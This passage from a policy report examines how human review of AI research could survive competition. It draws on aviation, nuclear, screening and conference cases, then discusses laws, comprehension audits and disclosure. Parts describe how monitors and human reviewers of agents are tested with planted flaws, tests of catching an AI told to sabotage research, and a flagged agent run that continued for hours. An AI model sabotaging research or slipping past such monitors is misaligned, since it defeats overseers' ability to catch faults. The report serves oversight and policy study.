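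In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation but made it illegal for supervisors at airliner makers to interfere with a reviewer's certification work. Supervisors who do so can face a civil penalty. Interference includes exerting undue pressure or assigning unrelated work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The U.S. Code also requires the FAA to approve each new reviewer a manufacturer has selected since January 2022.

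These rules protect a reviewer's authority to stop work. The professionals in the farming cooperative trial had that authority and rarely used it against their agent. A ban on interference helps a reviewer who sees a fault and is afraid to report it, but it does nothing for one who misses the fault. Enforcement also depends on evidence of pressure, and a reviewer may feel pressure from a deadline even if nobody says anything.

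### Examinations for reactor operators

In the United States, anyone who operates the controls of a nuclear reactor needs a licence, which lasts six years. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor. Three years later, Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set requirements for operators' training and re-examination. From 1987, every operator had to pass a written examination and an operating test, both given by the NRC, to renew their licence.

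The examinations found weak operators before an emergency exposed them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewal of Licenses and Requalification Requirements for Licensed Operators* (1994) reports that the pass rate for individuals rose from 83% to 91% by 1991. Inspectors also rated plants' training programmes unsatisfactory in 10 of the first 79 evaluations, compared with 6 of the next 120. Two thirds of the unsatisfactory programmes had serious problems with emergency procedures, and some plants had not retrained their operators after changing those procedures.

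In 1994 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped examining every operator itself. The plants would set and grade the exams, and the NRC would inspect each plant's programme at least once every two years. It could still give its own tests if it lost confidence in a plant. The agency expected its own annual costs to fall from $2.85 million to $1.4 million and the plants' combined annual costs to fall by about $1.24 million. The plants' expected saving was only about $11,000 for each of roughly 110 power reactors.

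The NRC had evidence that the plants could assess their own operators. In a pilot in late 1991, its examiners and the plants' evaluators assessed the same operating crews independently, and their results agreed. Vermont objected that the old examinations had exposed an unsatisfactory programme at its plant, Vermont Yankee. The NRC replied that inspections would also have found the problems. Illinois argued that training was unlikely to stay as good without regular independent tests, because the tests gave plants a reason to maintain it. The pilot could not test this claim, because the NRC was still examining every operator at the time.

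The Code of Federal Regulations still requires a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. Operators also have to practice a list of 27 control tasks and failures, 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. They can do most of this on a simulator. To keep a licence active, they have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can return to the controls.

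Seven shifts are 56 hours, or about 11% of a working quarter. This is close to the afternoon a week in the earlier example of deliberate practice, although an operator's shifts are also useful work. In 1987 most US reactors belonged to regulated utilities with local monopolies, so time in the simulator did not put a utility behind a rival. The nuclear case therefore shows that examinations can maintain a skill for decades, but it is weak evidence on whether the examinations would have lasted under competition.

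### The second radiologist

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The second reading catches some cancers that the first misses, but it takes radiologists' time, which is often scarce. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could replace most of these second readings. The software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only the highest-risk images went to two radiologists. The others went to one, who also saw the software's assessment.

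*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) gives the final results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. The medical news site ecancer reported interim results in which AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That reduces two readings per woman to about 1.1, so most women's mammograms had a single human reader.

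Cancers that appeared between screenings, including those the readers missed, were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, so even 106,000 women were too few to show that the new arrangement prevented such cancers. If the detection rates are the share of all cancers, including the later ones, that were found at screening, the figures imply that screening found about 29% more cancers in the AI group. In that case, most of the improvement in the detection rate came from finding additional cancers, some of which might never have caused harm.

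Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of relaxing a human step for a good reason. The researchers compared the old and new arrangements on real patients, waited long enough to count cancers that emerged later, and kept a person in every decision. But the trial measured how well radiologists and software worked together during the study, not how well the radiologists would read scans without the software after ten years of fewer readings. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason to worry about that.

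Public health services run Swedish screening, so competition played little part and the pressure came from workload. A health service under that pressure can wait for a trial more easily than a company that expects its rivals to go ahead without one.

### A conference asks authors to explain themselves

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, and researchers compete for places there because hiring committees value them. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee, the 99 researchers who choose the papers, wrote that it worried AI now lets people solve important problems without understanding them. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules. It also feared talks by authors who could not answer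 basic questions about their own papers.

The committee voted to limit each author to five submissions, publish all submissions with the authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a video of 20 to 30 minutes with a human author visible. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

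Authors do most of the work the videos require. Huiberts (2026), in *The STOC Video*, describes spending half a week on a polished video for the 2026 conference, though the 2027 videos need no polish. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665 submissions, so at 25 minutes per video, watching every video once would take about 694 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. Reviewing the papers takes far longer.

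The number of submissions was slightly above the committee's upper estimate and about double the previous year's, so the cap on submissions per author did not keep the total near its old level. Such a cap cannot stop more people from submitting. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

The video resembles the comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose and takes less effort, but an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and nobody interrupts to ask why an alternative proof fails. Hiring committees could ask such questions. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) recommends guidelines by a group of theory faculty, who urge departments to test candidates' understanding more thoroughly, for example in a talk at the blackboard. The group also proposes considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards.

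That limit changes what researchers compete for. If a fourth paper earns no credit, a candidate has less to lose by spending the time understanding the first three. However, the guidelines aren't legally binding, and a department that ignores them loses nothing immediately. Fortnow also expects that once departments use disclosures of AI use to judge candidates, authors will word those disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly.

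Other conferences also face a surge in submissions. ICLR, a machine learning conference, limits most authors to 20 papers for 2027 and newcomers to one. FOCS, STOC's sister conference, has not decided on a submission limit or author videos. Its organisers are asking researchers about both in a non-binding survey that closes in January 2027 (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026, *FOCS community survey*). STOC will not announce its decisions until February 2027, so it is too early to say whether its author videos exposed anyone who did not understand their own paper.

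### Visible harm, few rivals and checkable rules

| Human step | When the harm or weakness became visible | Competition | What outsiders could check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine hand-flying | Mostly after accidents | Many airlines | Flight data, which few airlines analysed | Left to airlines, and some discouraged it |
| Stall-recovery training | After the 2009 crash | Many airlines, all under one rule | Simulator records | Compulsory from 2019 |
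| Boeing's delegated review | After two crashes | One main rival | Signatures, but hardly pressure | Weak in effect; new law in 2020 |
| Reactor operators' examinations | In the examinations | Little | Examination results | Kept, with less direct testing since 1994 |
| Second reading of mammograms | At later screenings and between them | Little | Cancers found and missed | Relaxed after a trial |
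| STOC's author videos | When an author cannot explain a paper | A few leading conferences | The video itself | In their first year |

Visible harm led to binding rules in aviation, but only after people had died. The reactor examinations did better because they revealed weak skills in advance. Testing researchers who review agents' work on examples with deliberately planted flaws could reveal weak reviewing skills in a similar way.

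Boeing's reviewers faced competitive pressure even though Airbus was the company's only large rival, because Boeing could expect most lost sales to go to Airbus. Stall training fared better, despite competition among dozens of airlines, because the same rule applied to all of them. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, having fewer teams usually lowers the risk, but Boeing's case suggests that two determined rivals are enough to create serious pressure. A small group can agree on a common rule more easily, as the conference committee did, but only if someone proposes one.

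Whether a step lasts may depend most on whether outsiders can check it. The steps that lasted left evidence outsiders could examine, such as a simulator session or an examination paper. Regulators had much more trouble checking a pilot's attention or a reviewer's freedom to object. A rule can also preserve the checkable part of a step while the judgment behind it weakens, as happened with pilots' call-outs and Boeing's approvals. These conclusions are tentative because the conditions overlap and the two best-measured steps also faced the least competition.

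### Where AI research differs

A reactor examiner knows what an operator should do when the coolant leaks, because the plant has written procedures for it. AI research has few such established standards. An examination could cover clear errors, such as tuning a method on the questions used to test it, but an examiner would have no established answer for which methods to scale up.

AI research also changes faster than the rules in these cases did. Airlines complied with the stall training rules ten years after the crash, and the reactor examinations began five years after Congress asked for them. The share of Anthropic's research work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The Swedish trial began in 2021 and published its final results in 2026. If a trial of an automated research checker took that long, its evidence would be about a system several generations old. Professional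 communities can move faster. STOC wrote and applied its rules within a year, but it could only do so by calling them experiments.

Secrecy makes compliance harder to check. STOC can publish every submission, and an aircraft maker has to show its design to a regulator before selling the aircraft. Outsiders see much less of frontier developers' internal research, as the redactions in METR's assessment showed. Some researchers are looking for measures that companies could compare. In *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, Kahn (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might be the key to coordinating a slowdown. Perplexity could help measure how capable a model is, but not how well people review the research behind it.

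AI developers also have rivals in several countries. Airbus and Boeing compete across borders too, but US airlines can only fly airliners the FAA has approved, so an American rule about the aircraft can reach both makers. A nuclear plant cannot move abroad to escape an examination. But a Chinese developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download without showing an American regulator how its researchers reviewed the work. A US rule on research review would therefore bind American companies and leave some of their rivals free to skip the review.

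## Laws, audits and agreements that could bind every developer

A law can hold rivals to the same standard, as the stall-training rule did for US airlines. Several AI laws now require frontier developers to assess and report risks, but none of the main ones requires anyone at a company to understand its AI research or reserves any research decision for a person. As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published assurance scheme that made further development depend on evidence that the responsible people understood what they were building.

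### What current laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, though most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

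The review before extensive internal use resembles a human approval step, but SB 53 does not specify that a person must do the reviewing. The review also happens after a model exists, so it would not stop a faulty training run from starting. The company's duties do not mention "meaningful human oversight". That phrase appears in the definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without such oversight.

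SB 53 could still protect a human step that a company chose to put in its framework, but only until the company removed it. If the framework required a senior researcher to approve every large run, a company that stopped getting those approvals would break the law. It could, however, lawfully delete the requirement, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because companies must follow whatever is in their frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to promise little.

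The law firm ZwillGen (2025) puts the maximum penalty under SB 53 at $1 million per violation, less than the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company at the revenue threshold takes in. The total could be much larger if the state counted each skipped approval as a separate violation, but the state would first have to find out about them. SB 53 helps by protecting certain employees who report violations. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

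New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires safety protocols, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues list it and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act among the rules that are prompting companies to adopt more formal safety processes, but they still conclude that no existing scheme tests understanding.

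In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories commit to sharing safety and security reports on their models with the EU's AI Office, and to going ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code includes no test of whether the people making that judgment understood the research.

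Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act does not clearly specify how much understanding is enough. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output. The Act also requires human approval for a decision that legislators considered dangerous enough to need it. When a system identifies people remotely by their biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

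Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. Those uses do not include agents that write training code inside an AI company, and the Act largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

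### Proposals in Congress and California

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

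- The FRONTIER Act, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

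Approval under the MONITOR Act would come from the government, and only at the end of the research. By then, a company might have no one on staff who understood how the model was developed, unless the regulator required an explanation as a condition of approval. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could observe the research as it happens, and the act's other two provisions could protect human steps in the research without mentioning them.

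Liability would make a company bear more of the harm it causes. In the earlier arithmetic, a step cost the company 9 and prevented 30 in harm, but the company dropped it because it bore only a fifth of that harm. If liability raised the company's share above 30%, it would keep the step even without a rule about review. But a court would have to trace the harm to the company's model, and a company can't pay more than it has.

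A shared limit on how fast companies may improve their models would reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping human review, because no company could use the hours saved by skipping it to pull ahead.

California is considering something similar. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing at every stage of training, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Pistillo and colleagues add that the agency wants companies to report automation levels, as Anthropic already does voluntarily, but those levels do not measure understanding. Gillian Hadfield, who helped devise comprehension audits, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra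 has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, and require independent checks of monthly safety reports. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Despite its name, the bill as reported does not require human decisions. But a cap would make human review easier to keep, because review slows research least when experiments are already waiting for chips.

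### A comprehension audit, step by step

A comprehension audit tests understanding directly. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for outside auditors who work inside a company for months and know enough to follow the research. The auditors examine a *contribution*, a unit of work that somebody is accountable for, such as a change to a training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

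*Selection.* The auditors watch upcoming training runs, releases and code changes, and can audit a limited number of contributions in each period. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as little evidence that anyone inspected the agents' output. They study the design, code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. If they find good evidence that the team understands the work, they may drop the audit and write a short report explaining why, but they can't drop audits of work picked at random.

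The team learns of the audit only when the auditors schedule the meeting, which must take place before anyone has time to make up for lost understanding. Bodkin and colleagues do not specify a number of days. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the project's history and can call in others. If the meeting does not take place in time, the contribution goes on hold, as it would after a failure, until the meeting happens.

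*Questions without AI.* The auditors spend up to ninety minutes asking what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it fails and how it changed. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if an answer rests on something they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it. The auditors can leave their agenda to follow up on an answer that sounds rehearsed.

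An audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap causes a failure. A gap in a less important part leads to a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing it. If the only person who understood a component has left the company, those who build on it must learn how it works, and Bodkin and colleagues consider two months reasonable for important systems. The team can ask for corrections and appeal to a review board, but any restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

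After a failure, work on the contribution stops. Any release that depends on it, including internal use, must also wait until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly or on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. These penalties fall on the organisation. Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining individuals, partly so that people have less reason to cheat.

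The audits grade how well a team understands its work, not how good its judgment is. A team should fail if its agents tuned a recipe on the questions used to test it and nobody on the team knew. If the team knew but wrongly thought this harmless, it could pass, because the grading rules call for a recommendation when a team makes an error of scientific judgment. Bodkin and colleagues give a similar fictional example, in which a team took a shortcut under deadline pressure and passed because it understood what it had put off. In their other example, a team answered the general questions well but failed on a follow-up. So a company could pass every audit and still make reckless decisions, though it would understand what it was deciding.

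The halt also has to be long enough to change behaviour. The developer in the earlier example produces 520 training recipes a quarter, so 17 random audits would reach about one recipe in 31. Suppose that understanding a recipe properly delays it by ten hours, and that a team that skips this work always fails its audit. Skipping then saves time on average unless a failed audit causes a delay of more than 306 hours, or about 13 days. If only half of the unprepared teams fail, the halt has to last about 25 days. The escalating penalties are important because a team that could cram for a few days and resume would have little reason to prepare. Auditing the riskiest work more often would shorten the halt needed for that work.

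### Can the auditors withstand the pressure?

No developer had piloted comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026, so their replies to critics rest on the design and on experience with other kinds of audit.

They accept that companies may weaken the audits to stay ahead, but reply that independent auditors and published reports would make this harder. They add that executives have their own reasons to keep understanding the research, though this holds mainly for faults that would spoil the company's own models. Finally, they argue that binding rules for all competing companies would protect the audits best, which amounts to conceding that a company might not keep the audits voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

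Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. An internal auditor may feel pressure to approve a release on schedule, and an outside one may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the company cannot choose its auditor and a separate body certifies the auditors. They concede that, with only a few frontier developers, an auditor who upset one would lose a large share of its possible clients. Auditors would risk less by upsetting a developer if a regulator assigned and paid them.

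California has begun to build such a system. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, the bill became law on September 9, 2026. It sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which a California Assembly analysis calls "effectively super-auditors". Tech trade associations opposed the bill. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Both laws cover assessments of AI systems and models, so the state would have to extend them before these auditors could examine people.

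Superficial audits are harder to rule out. To prevent them, Bodkin and colleagues rely on qualified auditors, deep access and short notice. But people who can follow frontier research are scarce, and AI companies want to hire them. Auditors may also use AI to prepare, so they could repeat one agent's view of work that the team approved on another agent's advice. Bodkin and colleagues require auditors to understand the work well enough to lead the meeting themselves, and want the review board to look for signs that auditors rely too much on AI.

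The proposed pilot would test part of this. Two auditors would grade 22 audits separately, and the pilot would succeed on this measure if they agreed at least 90% of the time, although they could agree and both be wrong. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was too weak to detect gaps. A company could learn more by including a few teams that it knew had not read their agents' work, without telling the auditors which ones.

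### What companies could disclose

Disclosure would be easier to introduce than audits. Pistillo and colleagues want a federal standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common disclosure standard. Under their proposal, each company would list the decisions it reserves for people, such as starting large training runs, deploying a model internally or shutting down agents. It would also describe how it makes sure the people deciding form their own views, and report any reserved decision that an agent made.

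Listing a step as protected doesn't ensure that people exercise judgment there, so the proposal adds a seeded-flaw test. The company would mix deliberately flawed agent proposals with real ones and report what share of the flawed ones people overrode. A low share would suggest that people were approving proposals without properly reviewing them.

US regulators require similar tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and counts how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. Like an examination for researchers, this kind of test is better for checking whether people catch clear errors than whether they judge research directions well.

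The biggest decisions are also made too rarely to allow many tests. Suppose an executive approves one large run a month and the company plants four flawed proposals a year. If the executive catches three of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. A regulator would need years to tell a careful executive from a careless one. Companies could pool results across many executives or test more often on smaller decisions, but people may check smaller decisions less carefully.

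Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and reporting how many get past both the automated monitors and the people who review what the monitors flag. Testing each layer separately can hide how much the whole system misses. For example, if monitors flag 90% of the flaws, later filters pass half of those on to a person, and the person recognises 80% of the ones they see, the company catches only 36% of the flaws (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8).

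A third figure would be the time between an agent's action and a person remedying it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Starting the review sooner would have saved little time.

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a wider set of measures and rated how feasible and commercially sensitive each would be. Four of the measures relate to human judgment.

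| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI's part in each major decision | Low to moderate | High | Whether the decision was good; staff may understate AI's part |
| Faults in AI's work, by how closely people reviewed it | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Faults that nobody has found yet |
| Test of whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Whether agents would try it without being told to |
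| Software record of how researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | How hard people think while reviewing |

The survey would ask, for instance, whether AI generated the options that people chose from, and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. It could reveal the kind of influence the agent had in the farming cooperative trial, but only if people noticed it, and most of the analysts in that trial did not. Counting overrides of planted proposals doesn't depend on people noticing the influence, so the two measures would work better together. Chan and colleagues also recommend combining measures, and would consider it a serious concern if AI took a larger part in major decisions while faults in its work increased.

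They also propose that companies list what agents may do with different levels of human approval. This complements Pistillo and colleagues' list of decisions reserved for people. A regulator could compare the two and look for actions that neither list covers.

Because some of this information is sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals. Companies could include it in the quarterly summaries they already submit in confidence under SB 53. But confidential reports would not reassure rivals, who could not see them, and industry totals would not show which company has stopped checking. To reduce the pressure to drop human steps, a regulator would have to publish at least whether each company met a minimum score.

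### Agreements between rivals

Companies could also agree on common steps, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

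Safety is not a general defence in American antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Companies have more freedom to jointly ask the government to impose a rule, since antitrust law generally protects such petitions.

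In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption might shelter agreements on prices or on shutting out new competitors, and guidance is easier to revise. But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing, so it would protect companies less than a waiver with the force of law.

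How much legal protection companies need depends on what they want to agree on. If they all agreed to hold back new models for 60 days, they would directly limit what customers can buy. If they agreed to let the same outside auditor test their reviewers and publish the scores, each company could still work as fast as it liked, so the agreement would probably be easier to defend legally. Requiring human approval before large runs falls in between, because it would cause a small delay.

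Legislation mostly avoids the antitrust problems that agreements between developers can raise. Companies that obey the same statute are not agreeing with one another, and the regulator can check compliance without rivals exchanging information about their research.

### The case against a mandate

*A law could keep requiring a step that has become useless.* If Swedish law had required two radiologists to read every mammogram, it would have had to be changed before hospitals could adopt the AI-supported method that found more cancers. AI research changes much faster than medicine. A 2025 analysis from the California Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that early safeguards may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make the risk impossible to reduce.

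A law could require a result and let companies choose the method. For example, it could require that a company's checks catch a certain share of planted faults, rather than that a person read every training recipe. The company could then replace its reviewers once it had shown that an automated checker did as well. Bodkin and colleagues are stricter and would require human oversight until developers can make a strong, evidence-based case that research is safe without it. The two positions differ most on unforeseen faults, which tests with planted faults cannot cover. A legislator could accept the first position for routine experiments and the second for decisions such as scaling up.

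Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues point out that its audits examine whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. A law requiring a signature before every large run would probably get signatures, whether or not the signers understood what they were approving. Worse, it could give the public confidence in a check that no longer caught anything, and leave the person who signed to take the blame.

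Tests that use planted faults and unannounced questions are harder to pass with documents alone, although companies would soon learn what the tests look like. Regulators could change the tests without changing the law, as they do with examinations for reactor operators. To avoid making scapegoats of reviewers, Bodkin and colleagues hold the team jointly responsible and make the organisation bear the consequences. Blocking a release after a failure should give managers a reason to allow reviewers enough time.

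*Developers outside the law's reach gain an advantage.* SB 53 defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, wherever they are based, but California would struggle to inspect a foreign developer with no staff or property in the state. Even a federal law would not bind every rival, and a company it covers might move its research abroad or hide it.

How much a law would help unregulated rivals depends on which steps it requires. A ten-hour review before each of 12 month-long runs would put a developer at most five days a year behind an unregulated rival, but human approval of every small experiment would put it much further behind. The objection is therefore weak unless the law covers much more than large runs. Companies that passed random comprehension audits would also lose little time, though one that failed might lose weeks.

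Bodkin and colleagues accept that a covert project could escape their audits, but argue that frontier research needs so much computing power that the company's own systems would record it. Such records would expose one large secret run more easily than many small ones. Bodkin and colleagues also exclude independent developers who run automated research on freely available models, as some already do without human review of the intermediate steps. They consider the frontier companies a much larger and more immediate threat because those companies have the best models, the most chips and the largest datasets.
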